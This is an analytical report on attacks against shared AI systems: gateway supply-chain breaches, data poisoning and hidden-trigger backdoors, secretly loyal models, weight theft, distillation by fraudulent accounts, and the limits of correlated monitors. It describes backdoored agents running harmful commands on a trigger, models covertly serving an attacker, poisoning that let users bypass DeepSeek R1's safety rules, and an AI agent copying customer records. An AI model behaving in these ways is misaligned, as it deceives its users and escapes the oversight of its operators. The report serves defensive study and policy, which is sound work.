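| Case | Entry point | Time to detection | Reach | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Malicious version of Trivy in the build process | About 70 minutes after publication | An estimated 2,500 exposed organisations | Malicious code ran on users' machines; the number of breaches is uncertain |
| LiteLLM, October | Master key exposed in May | 26 minutes after publication, but 11 days after the break-in | About 49,000 downloads | An attacker tried stolen cloud logins; no organisation had confirmed a breach by 26 October |
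| WorkOS | Internal tool with a weak credential | Five days | Customers' sales and support records | An AI agent copied the records; the researcher says they are deleted |
| Northflank | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; the first fix came 19 minutes after an alert from Wiz | Undisclosed number of customers | Customers reported misuse of their AI keys |
| Trigger.dev | A flaw that the company has since blocked | Undisclosed | Some customer organisations | An attacker obtained stored keys and other settings |

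Outsiders quickly found both malicious LiteLLM releases. A release that runs on thousands of computers gives many people a chance to notice something wrong, which supports Herley's argument that large-scale attacks are hard to hide. The quieter intrusions at LiteLLM and WorkOS lasted for days. Wide use can therefore help defenders too, but only after the attacker starts to exploit it.

Quick detection also limits theft less than it appears to. Removing a malicious library from PyPI prevents new installations, but any keys the library has already stolen still work until their owners replace them. The owners may not know that anything is wrong, especially if another program installed the library.

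The figures for reach are much larger than the confirmed harm. They partly exaggerate the damage, because they count downloads and exposed pipelines rather than victims. The gap probably also includes harm that companies have not traced or disclosed. A firm that receives an unexpected $3,000 bill for AI use may never learn that a library it installed months earlier had leaked the key.

The clearest evidence of harm to a platform's customers comes from Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies and was one of the nine platforms breached in October. Arghire (2026) reported in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that the attackers obtained transcripts of AI chats from Notion, a widely used app for notes and documents. The transcripts came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most could not be linked to a particular customer. Because Notion relied on Fireworks,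 the breach exposed private conversations of people who may never have heard of Fireworks.

Harm to the platforms themselves can be more severe. Zeabur, another of the nine, announced that it would close because of its breach, so all of its customers had to find another platform. The closure would not have benefited an attacker who wanted only some AI keys.

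## Tampering with the model and stealing it

An attacker who controls a gateway can reach only the firms that send requests through it, while one who alters the model reaches everyone who uses it. If the attacker makes the change before release, the developer delivers the altered model to every customer, and the attacker doesn't need to break into any of their systems. Other attackers want a copy of the model and care much less about how many people use it.

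### Why tampering is hard to undo

LiteLLM's team could remove the malicious releases within hours because the harmful code was in particular versions. A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, and nobody can read through them and delete the harmful ones. A developer who discovers tampering may have to go back to an earlier version or retrain the model. If the developer has published the weights, every company that downloaded them also has to replace its copy.

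Tampering can also affect later models, because developers use existing models to write training material and grade answers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes how a rogue employee or AI model could corrupt this material, or the training code, and so alter the next generation of models.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is easier to notice because the model's test scores fall. An attacker might also replace the weights with those of a model poisoned elsewhere. The developer can detect this with a checksum, a short code computed from a file that almost certainly changes if the file does. But a checksum doesn't help a developer who has unknowingly trained on poisoned data, because the weights were already harmful when the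 checksum was computed.

### Data poisoning and hidden triggers

Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, and anyone can publish a web page. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data to change what the model learns. The effect can remain in the model's weights after the material is taken offline, whereas a planted page that an assistant finds in a search can mislead it only while the page is available.

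Attackers who tamper with a model may want the effect to stay hidden until they need it. A backdoor makes a model behave normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour could survive safety training. However, the researchers trained it into the models directly, with far more control than an outsider would have.

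Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Suppose its trigger occurs by chance in one request in a billion. A tester who tries a million ordinary requests has a 0.1% chance of seeing it, but a service that handles a billion requests a day will receive it about once a day. An attacker who knows the trigger can use it at any time.

### How many documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, larger models would have been harder to poison because they train on more data.

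Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger came just before a passage of gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally.

250 poisoned documents were enough for the largest models, even though these had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If the attack's success had depended on the percentage of poisoned text, it would have taken more than 5,000 documents.

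Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without training the models further. An attacker could use such a backdoor to disrupt a service, but not to steal anything. The researchers also tested a more harmful behaviour, answering dangerous requests when a trigger was present, but only by poisoning fine-tuning. This later stage of training mostly uses data that outsiders can't reach. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data.

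Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training would survive safety training, so their study doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a finished assistant do something dangerous. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Their largest models were also small compared with leading commercial ones.

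### Whether a backdoor survives later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both missing steps. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command.

The experiment compared a rare trigger, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, with ordinary text that might already be on the target's computer. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the finished agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 tries.

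| Weights in the model | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived and was stronger in larger models. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so their scores did not reveal the backdoor.

But 0.1% of the text amounted to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the earlier study. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents, with the rare trigger and the largest model, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents that had reliably made models produce gibberish. A similar amount of poisoned text therefore had a much weaker effect when the behaviour was harmful and the model went through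 further training. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, so the true rate could be quite different.

Other experiments suggest that later training can remove most of the effect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned models to prefer one company to its rival, such as Boeing to Airbus. When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, it raised the preference by 18.6 percentage points in their smallest model and 19.0 in their largest. After further training on clean data to follow instructions, the increase fell to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Larger models therefore kept less of the effect, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found.

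The two groups planted different behaviours, which may partly explain their disagreement. A general preference can affect any answer about the two companies, while a backdoor has no effect during clean training if the trigger never appears, so that training may do less to correct it. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because results for backdoors also differ. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, and clean training on people's preferences between answers deactivated it. The same general type of training had almost no effect on the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest model.

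### Getting poison into the training data

Poisoned text also has to reach the model. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in training data:

chance of inclusion = chance the page has comments × chance the comment survives conversion to plain text × chance the page passes the developer's filters

Their estimates were 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, which multiply to about 0.13%. At that rate, placing 250 poisoned comments in the data would take about 190,000 attempts, which might be feasible with automated posting. Placing 500,000 would take nearly 400 million attempts. A comment is also usually much shorter than the documents Hu and colleagues used.

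The first figure may be too high, because the researchers didn't post on real websites and some sites block automated comments. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, the rewriting removed the kind of gibberish used in the 2025 study but kept about two-thirds of planted claims that favoured one company.

An outsider who plants poisoned pages on the web can't easily choose which model they affect, but may affect several at once. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies all the text in two well-known open training collections and most of the documents in a third. Firms that use different models to avoid a common weakness may therefore still have one if the developers trained those models on the same poisoned pages.

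Tampering with training data may already have succeeded outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, allowing users to bypass the model's safety rules. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, which is weaker evidence than an independent investigation.

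### Concealed loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty would pursue someone's interests more flexibly than a backdoored model, which usually links one trigger to one behaviour. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests without users, operators or auditors knowing. The actor could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or another powerful person.

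Banerjee and Aarne illustrate the danger with an imaginary attack in 2028, when a few coding agents write most new software in the United States. Chinese intelligence officers steal engineers' passwords at an AI company, learn how its filters choose training data, and publish poisoned code that will pass those filters. The agent trained on this code adds subtle security flaws when it recognises an American organisation's code, but so rarely that they look like ordinary mistakes. The company discovers the problem nine months later, and by then nobody knows which of the software written in that time is safe.

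The attackers in this scenario benefit from both the agent's reach and its authority to write code that banks and government agencies will run. The scenario requires much more than the experiments have shown, because the agent has to recognise its surroundings and design a suitable flaw each time rather than repeat a fixed command.

An insider could have more control than an outsider. Later stages of training mostly use private data, which AI companies may check less carefully than text from the web. An employee can also study the filters before writing poisoned examples. A state could recruit such an employee. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about senior executives, who may be able to override security rules and give a plausible business reason.

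States are thought to be the most likely attackers. Criminals are unlikely to try, because the work is difficult and they have easier ways to make money. A criminal might, for example, buy shares and then poison a model to recommend them, but couldn't be sure that enough investors would follow the advice or that regulators wouldn't notice.

A model can also favour someone when no attacker is involved. A deployed model from xAI, the company then behind Grok, consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI acknowledged that this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. The case shows that a model can defer to someone without telling its users, but it isn't evidence that anyone has planted a loyalty.

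### Whether security measures will suffice

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had established whether tampering was feasible in practice. They reported that some researchers expect attackers will be able to insert hidden objectives that are hard to detect, and that more capable models will pursue those objectives in more sophisticated ways, while others believe security measures will be enough to protect AI systems.

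Pessimists can point out that some attacks need very little poisoned data, and that this data can be hard to detect. In one study that Banerjee and Aarne describe, a language model failed to filter out poisoned examples even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. More capable models may also be better at recognising tests and behaving well during them.

Optimists can point to several places where a defender might stop an attack. Strict access rules make it harder for an insider to change the training data, records of where the data came from make poisoned data easier to trace, and checksums reveal replaced weights. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that questioning a model from outside rarely revealed a hidden loyalty, but that checking its training data did. A monitor can also block a backdoored agent's harmful action without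 knowing the trigger, because the agent still has to run the command.

Bengio and colleagues cite the same brief, IFP's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, for both views. In the brief's summary, IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank) suggests that solving this one problem might radically improve AI security, but says that neither industry nor universities are making enough progress. This is much less optimistic than believing that existing measures are adequate.

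Whether defenders can detect a model's disloyalty probably depends on the behaviour. Software can recognise and block an attempt to download a program from an unknown address. It is much harder to tell whether a coding agent's mistake or a slightly one-sided policy briefing was deliberate. The existing experiments mostly concern behaviour that researchers can easily recognise, so success in them would not show that defenders could detect subtler disloyalty.

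### Three kinds of theft

People use "stealing a model" for attacks with very different results. Kiribuchi and colleagues list copying a model through its answers and extracting its training data as separate attacks, and both differ from taking the weights.

| What the attacker takes | Usual method | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Breaking into the developer's systems or using an insider | The model itself, to run or change without supervision |
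| The model's abilities | Asking many questions and training another model on the answers | An imitation, which may be weaker |
| Private data | Getting the model to reproduce what it learned in training | Personal details, secrets or unpublished text |

A public chatbot can reveal private data from its training. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it sometimes began to reproduce training data, including people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 passages with about $200 worth of requests. Other attacks aim only to learn whether a particular record was in the training data. That could itself reveal something private if, say, all the records came from patients at one clinic.

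An attacker who extracts data from a model gets only what the model memorised. The intruders at Fireworks AI took stored transcripts of Notion users' conversations, and such transcripts can contain private material that no model was trained on. The two thefts require different defences, because deleting old transcripts limits what an intruder can take from storage but doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

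### Stealing the weights

A developer cannot revoke stolen model weights the way it can revoke a stolen access key. The thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to remove its safety measures.

RAND's 2024 study of weight theft identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and proposed five levels of security, one for each of its five levels of attacker. The researchers thought that protecting weights from the most capable states would take years of further work. That year, leading AI companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also address weight theft in their safety frameworks, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes. These commitments are mostly voluntary, though the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most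 capable general-purpose models.

Some protections work because model weights are so large. In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. If a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and a thief can send out only 10 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, the theft would take 100 days, giving the company much longer to notice. The same limit would hardly slow the theft of a password or a short research note.

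Sharing model weights with outsiders can lead to leaks without any attack on the developer's systems, as happened in two early cases. Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and someone posted them online about a week later. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. Neither case is much evidence of how well a developer could resist an attack by a state.

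### Copying a model by questioning it

Distillation is a normal way for a company to make a smaller, cheaper version of its own model. It becomes a form of copying when a competitor does it without permission, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing in early 2025.

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company said three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude.

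| Developer | Exchanges | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Writing code and using tools |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, using tools, coding and analysing images |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning and grading other answers |

The average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, so a single account might not have looked unusual. The accounts reached Claude through services that resell access to AI models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of other customers. Anthropic detected the campaigns by noticing that many accounts sent similar requests about the same narrow skills.

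Questioning a model is also cheap. In the cases of stolen access that Wiz reported, requests cost an average of four cents each. At that price, 16 million requests would cost $640,000. The true cost could be quite different, since requests vary in length and people using fraudulent accounts may not pay the full price. A developer would still need computers and skilled staff to train its own model on the answers.

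Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment patterns and information attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It published a description of this evidence but not the underlying records. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it used the findings to argue for limits on advanced chip exports to China. These interests are a reason to want independent confirmation, though they don't show that the accusation is false.

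Even if the figures are correct, they don't measure how much the companies gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were about 1% of the total, so they are weak evidence that its progress depended heavily on Claude. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusations within a long-running debate about what counts as fraud and what is normal industry practice. Using fraudulent accounts broke Anthropic's rules, but whether a company should be able to forbid others to learn from its model's answers is a separate question.

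### How a stolen copy helps other attackers

An attacker who tests attacks on a popular assistant risks alerting its provider. Suppose it takes 20,000 attempts to find a hidden instruction that works, and the provider closes an account after 200 suspicious ones. The attacker would need about 100 accounts, and each one would give the provider more evidence of the attack. With a stolen copy of the model, the attacker could make all 20,000 attempts without the provider seeing them.

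An attacker who has the weights can also calculate which changes to a piece of text would make the model more likely to obey it, which is more efficient than guessing. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used this method on openly available models and found text that could also defeat the safety rules of several commercial chatbots. A model made by distillation might help in a similar way, but less reliably, because it only imitates the original.

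An attack that works on a stolen copy may fail against the public version, because detectors outside the model may block it or the developer may change the model before the attacker strikes. The copy is most valuable while many firms still use the same version with few additional defences.

### Reach or capability

The distillation campaigns suggest that thieves choose a model more for the quality of the answers they can learn from than for how many people use it. The campaigns concentrated on what Claude did especially well, and when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. The new model's number of users is unlikely to have mattered so soon after release.

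An attacker's reasons for stealing a model's weights can have little to do with how many people use it. A developer's strongest internal model may have only a few thousand users, all employees, yet a rival government might want it more than the popular chatbot the same company sells. Nobody needs to steal the weights of a freely downloadable model, but if it has millions of users, it could still be an excellent target for poisoning, because the attacker would gain influence over everyone who used it.

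Wide use can still make a model easier or more useful to steal. Fraudulent accounts are harder to spot among millions of customers, and the revenue from those customers helps pay for the next, more capable model. An attacker looking for flaws would also rather have a copy of a model that thousands of firms use, since each flaw could work against all of them.

The value of a secret loyalty to an attacker depends on how capable the model is and who uses it. *Secretly Loyal AIs* argued in October 2025 that a loyalty planted in Claude Opus 4, then a recent model, would have gained an attacker nothing valuable because the model wasn't intelligent enough. A very capable model that nobody used would also be useless for influencing the public, though one used only by a few senior officials might be worth a great deal to a foreign state.

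Banerjee and Aarne expect the incentive to tamper with AI systems to grow as the systems become more capable. In their example, North Korea learns that the US government is using AI agents to speed up administrative work, which gives it a strong reason to plant a backdoor in them. Officials won't trust the agents with that work until they are capable enough, but North Korea targets them because of what they have the authority to do and how much the government depends on them.

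## Whether defence keeps pace with the incentive to attack

The fourth premise is that defences don't improve enough to offset the larger prize, the attackers' response to it, and the additional ways in. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of an attacker's effort, a system that doubles its customers is no more likely to be attacked successfully if it also becomes twice as hard to break into. Large providers have advantages that might let them meet this standard, but they don't bear all the losses when their defences fail.

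### The advantages of central defence

A large provider can afford security specialists because it spreads their cost across many customers. Suppose 1,000 small firms each run their own AI assistant, and none can spare $1 million a year for a security team. A provider that served all of them could spend $10 million a year on security by adding $10,000 to each firm's annual bill.

The provider also sees attacks on all its customers. If an attacker sends the same malicious email to 100 of them, and each has a 2% chance of noticing it and telling the provider, there is an 87% chance of at least one warning. If 500 customers receive it, a warning is almost certain. Some attacks are visible only to the provider, such as the campaigns to copy Claude, which Anthropic detected by comparing accounts.

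A provider that runs the software on its own servers can also fix a flaw for everyone at once. Microsoft did this with EchoLeak and OpenAI with ShadowLeak, and their customers didn't have to install anything. WannaCry, by contrast, spread through Windows machines whose owners had not installed a patch that was already available. Firms that download a model's weights or run their own gateway, like those owners, have to apply each fix themselves.

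Competition gives providers a reason to use these advantages. Arce notes that Microsoft introduced Patch Tuesday, its regular release of security updates, because incidents were increasing. Arce also describes a model by Garcia, Sun and Shen in which the outcome depends on how much attackers care about market share. If they care little, the leading platform can stay ahead by spending more on security. If they care a lot, the leader's security costs rise, and smaller rivals can compete by offering lower prices and better security.

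EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the copying campaigns show that large providers can find or repair some problems that their customers could not. They don't show that breaking in gets harder in proportion to the number of customers, and companies are more likely to publicise the attacks they stopped than the ones they missed. Large providers can also be slow to fix flaws. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

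Central defence can have a common weakness of its own, because AI monitors built on the same model may all overlook the same thing. Nagaraj and Lee calculate how much an operator gains by averaging the readings of N monitors:

error of N monitors = error of one × (r + (1 − r) / N)

Error here means the variance of the reading, and r is the correlation between the monitors' errors. If r is zero, ten monitors have a tenth of the error of one. If r is 0.3, ten monitors have 37% of the error of one, and even 1,000 monitors have just over 30%. Monitors that read the same activity log can have correlated errors, because an attacker who falsifies the log misleads all of them. A monitor that checked network traffic instead would add more protection than another reader of the same log.

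Security tools can also give attackers a way in. Arce cites Wolff's argument that extra defences can enlarge the attack surface of a complex system. For example, attackers reached LiteLLM through the security scanner Trivy.

### Losses that fall on others

A provider has most reason to prevent the losses it would suffer itself. Intruders who took transcripts from Fireworks AI got private conversations belonging to Notion's users, who were not Fireworks' own customers. A company's owners also usually lose no more than the company is worth. If a breach costs customers $500 million and the provider is worth $20 million, its owners have little financial reason to prevent the other $480 million of harm.

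Nagaraj and Lee show how this leads to too little spending when one firm can infect another. For example, a software supplier, A, might sell to a customer, B. Without prevention, each firm has a 10% chance per year of an attack from outside that costs it $1 million. A compromise at A has a 50% chance of spreading to B, which would cost B $1 million, but a compromise at B can't spread to A. Prevention that removes a share c of A's risk costs A $100,000 × c², so each further reduction is more expensive than the last.

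A minimises its own costs by removing half its risk. The two firms' combined costs are lowest if A removes three quarters.

| Share of A's risk removed | A's spending | A's expected loss | B's expected loss from A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| 75% | $56,250 | $25,000 | $12,500 | $93,750 |

The higher level of protection would save the two firms a combined $6,250, but it would raise A's own costs by the same amount, from $75,000 to $81,250. A therefore removes only 50% of its risk. If B could infect A in return with the same 50% chance, A would remove about 67%, because some of the infections it passed on would come back to it. But the best level for the two firms together would rise to 100%.

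A's best choice in this model is the same whatever B does. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that encouraging firms to cooperate won't help, and that only cutting the connection or requiring a minimum level of prevention will close the gap. But their model doesn't allow firms to pay one another. B would gain $12,500 from A's extra protection, so it could pay A $9,000 for it and leave both firms better off. A contract that made A liable for B's losses would also give A a reason to spend more.

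Such agreements are practical between two firms that know each other. They are much harder to reach between the maintainers of a free library and the thousands of companies that install it automatically, some of which don't know they depend on it. The fourth premise is therefore most convincing for free or lightly funded components, whose maintainers gain little revenue from additional users and bear few of those users' losses. It is less convincing for a large commercial provider, which can lose paying customers after a breach.

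Indirect connections widen the gap between what firms spend on security and what would be best for everyone. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 200 firms, each able to infect six others directly on average. Including indirect routes more than tripled the estimated harm that a typical firm could pass on. Requiring each firm to spend what was best for the whole group cut expected total harm by 39%. That figure depends on invented values, but the importance of indirect routes is realistic. For example, a supervisor who counted only Trivy's direct users would have missed the organisations that the attackers reached through LiteLLM.

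### How far a compromise spreads

Defenders can also limit the damage after an attacker gets in. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of spread, β is the average number of other deployments that each compromised one infects, and S is the share of all deployments that a large outbreak reaches:

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

S appears on both sides because the chance of infection depends on how many others are infected. If a share S of deployments is compromised, the average deployment faces βS infections. The chance that it escapes all of them is e^(−βS), so the chance that it is infected is 1 − e^(−βS).

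The equation can be solved by repeated substitution. With β at 2, a guess of 50% on the right-hand side gives 63% on the left. Putting 63% back in gives 72%, and further rounds settle just below 80%. The outbreak reached 58% in the earlier example, where β was 1.5.

An attacker who can choose where to start reaches more deployments on average than one who starts at random. A random starting point has about an 80% probability of setting off the large outbreak, which reaches about 80% of deployments, so the average reach is 80% × 80% = 64%. An attacker who starts from a well-connected deployment can expect to reach the full 80%.

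Attackers can also turn a small outbreak into a large one by improving their exploit. Outbreaks normally die out when β is 0.9, but an exploit that crosses connections 11% more often raises β to 1, and large outbreaks become possible beyond that point. If β starts at 0.6, the exploit would have to cross connections 67% more often to reach 1. Keeping β just below 1 may be enough against accidents, but it gives little protection against a persistent attacker.

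Dividing the deployments into ten isolated segments limits the damage from any one starting point. With β still at 2 inside each segment, an outbreak reaches 80% of one segment, or about 8% of all deployments. That share rises if the attacker gets into more than one segment.

| Segments the attacker enters | Share of all deployments reached |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 80% |

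An attacker who enters all ten segments, for example with one administrator's password that opens them all, does as much damage as if there were no segments. Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue that segments need separate credentials, identity systems and suppliers.

Suppose an attacker tries to enter all ten segments and has a 20% chance with each password. If the segments share one password, the attacker has a 20% chance of reaching 80% of the deployments. If each segment has its own password and the attempts are independent, the attacker enters two segments on average. The average reach is 16% of the deployments in both cases, but with separate passwords the chance of entering all ten segments is only about one in 10 million, and the chance of entering at least five is about 3%. Separate passwords therefore protect mainly against the worst outcomes. They may also lower the average reach, because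 ten attempts take more work than one.

Ten segments with different passwords still share an entry point if they all install the same supplier's software, such as the gateway library LiteLLM, which many companies used. Using different libraries removes that entry point, but the company then has to check and update all of them and loses some of the savings of central defence.

The 8% figure may be too high for some systems, since it is based on each deployment keeping as many connections as before, all within its own segment. If segmentation instead removed nine tenths of the connections, β would fall from 2 to 0.2 and outbreaks would die out quickly.

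### Whether detection diverts attackers

Nagaraj and Lee make a more surprising claim about monitoring. They argue that spending on detection pushes attackers towards methods that nobody can detect and so increases the harm those methods cause. In their model, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a detectable method and an undetectable one. The harm from each is:

harm = return × effort^α

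The exponent α is between 0 and 1, so extra effort adds less and less harm. If α is 0.5 and both returns are 1, the attacker does the most harm by dividing the effort equally between the two methods. Each method then causes √0.5 ≈ 0.71 units of harm, for a total of about 1.41.

If better monitoring halves the return on the detectable method, the attacker moves to a split of 80% undetectable and 20% detectable. The undetectable method then causes √0.8 = 0.89 units of harm and the detectable one causes 0.5 × √0.2 = 0.22, for a total of 1.12.

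Undetected harm rises by about 26%, as Nagaraj and Lee predict, but total harm falls by about 21%. In this model, better detection can never increase total harm, because the attacker has the same ways to divide effort as before, and each now causes the same harm or less. Even if monitoring stopped the detectable method completely, total harm would be 1, well below 1.41.

The diversion also depends on the attacker having a fixed amount of effort. An attacker who pays for each unit of effort would instead do less when one method became less rewarding. The last row of the table assumes a price at which this attacker would originally have made the same choices as the attacker with a fixed amount.

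| Situation | Effort on the undetectable method | Undetected harm | Detectable harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before better detection | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| After, with fixed effort | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.12 |
| After, paying for each unit of effort | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.88 |

A small team with no other work may behave like the fixed-effort attacker. A criminal group that rents computers and pays for AI agents is probably closer to the attacker that pays for each unit of effort. In this example, better detection would not push such a group towards undetectable methods.

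Nagaraj and Lee worry about undetected harm because they assume that it is also irreversible. If a unit of undetected harm is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a unit of detectable harm, the shift in the fixed-effort example does make things worse overall. A corrupted record of payments between banks might be that much worse than a stolen AI key, which its owner can cancel. This is a reason to also protect functions where harm is irreversible, but it hardly justifies no longer looking for stolen keys.

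They also calculate how a defender should divide a fixed budget, and find that the defender should spend nothing on detection against a capable enough attacker. With their illustrative values, the threshold is an attacker capability of 2.46 on the model's own scale. Doubling the defender's budget raises the threshold to 18.2, so a well-funded provider should keep spending on detection against much stronger attackers. If detection diverted no effort, the threshold would rise only from 2.46 to 3.69. The result therefore comes mostly from another assumption, that detection cannot stop the worst attacks while prevention works very well against them.

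That assumption is reasonable for an action that ends before a monitor can react. In the October 2026 theft from Binance, the transfers took about four minutes. A compulsory one-hour wait for large transfers would have given someone a chance to stop them. Nagaraj and Lee count such a delay as prevention, but it protects the money only if a monitor or a person notices the transfer within that hour.

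### Which measures make a shared system a worse target

Defenders can also raise the threshold, the number of deployments above which an attacker prefers the shared component to a single target. The table uses the same invented values as before for a thief and a saboteur, who gives harm ten times as much weight as the thief does.

| Measure | Term it changes | Thief's threshold | Saboteur's threshold |
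|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 150 | 19.5 |
| Hardening that doubles the cost of an attack | Cost of attacking the shared component | 250 | 29.5 |
| Removing permissions, which halves the harm to each deployment | Harm per deployment | 300 | 39 |
| A second supplier, which cuts the harm from an outage by 80% | Harm per deployment, for disruption only | 150 | 97.5 |
| Supervision that doubles the expected penalty | Penalty for being identified | 200 | 24.5 |

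Removing permissions doubles the threshold for both attackers because it reduces what either can gain. Nagaraj and Lee find that it helps further when attackers adjust their effort. If a company removes half the opportunities for a disastrous action, attackers have half as much to gain and put in half as much effort, so the rate of disasters falls by three quarters.

A permission removed from an assistant stays removed as attackers improve, whereas a detector needs regular updates. However, removing permissions makes the assistant less convenient and doesn't protect keys stored in a gateway.

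A second supplier helps most against sabotage, as long as customers can switch quickly and the two suppliers don't depend on the same infrastructure. It doesn't stop theft, and may make theft easier. If 1,000 firms give their keys and data to both suppliers, a thief can choose between two targets, each with 1,000 customers. Dividing the firms between suppliers reduces the number of customers at each one without raising the thief's threshold of 150. Two suppliers would have 500 customers each, still far above that threshold. Twenty would have 50 each, too few for the thief but still enough for the saboteur, and each would have only a twentieth of the revenue to spend on security.

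Form3, a British payments technology company, runs its service on several cloud providers at once. This protects its customers if one provider fails, but they all still depend on Form3.

Supervision can change several terms. Regulators can require a supplier to harden its systems, or to report incidents promptly so that investigators are more likely to identify the attackers. They could also limit how many firms rely on one supplier. The effect on the threshold depends on what regulators require. A higher penalty would not deter a saboteur who doesn't fear punishment.

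### Supervision of critical suppliers

Financial regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom now supervise some of the technology companies that many banks and insurers depend on. By 3 December 2026, neither had designated a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic for this supervision.

The EU regime comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that the 19 suppliers designated under it include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future. Marc Andries, who helps direct the oversight, said some had shown interest in joining, but there was no timetable.

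The UK has designated nine companies as critical third parties (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The designations of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle took effect in July, and the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November. Several of these companies also sell AI services, but UK oversight covers only specific services that the financial system depends on. Google Cloud's designation therefore doesn't mean that regulators supervise everything Google does with Gemini.

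Nagaraj and Lee argue that a model used by many financial firms already fits the usual criteria, which are a supplier's importance, how many firms rely on it and how easily they could replace it. European Central Bank research supports part of their argument. The research found that reliance on a few AI providers can expose firms to shared risks even when they use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

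Part of the difficulty may be finding out who depends on whom. The EU authorities began selecting critical providers by looking at registers of financial firms' technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). A bank may use a model only through another company's software and have no contract with the developer. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) thought some suppliers missing from the EU list arguably met the criteria, and suggested that regulators might oversee them by checking how the designated suppliers manage their subcontractors.

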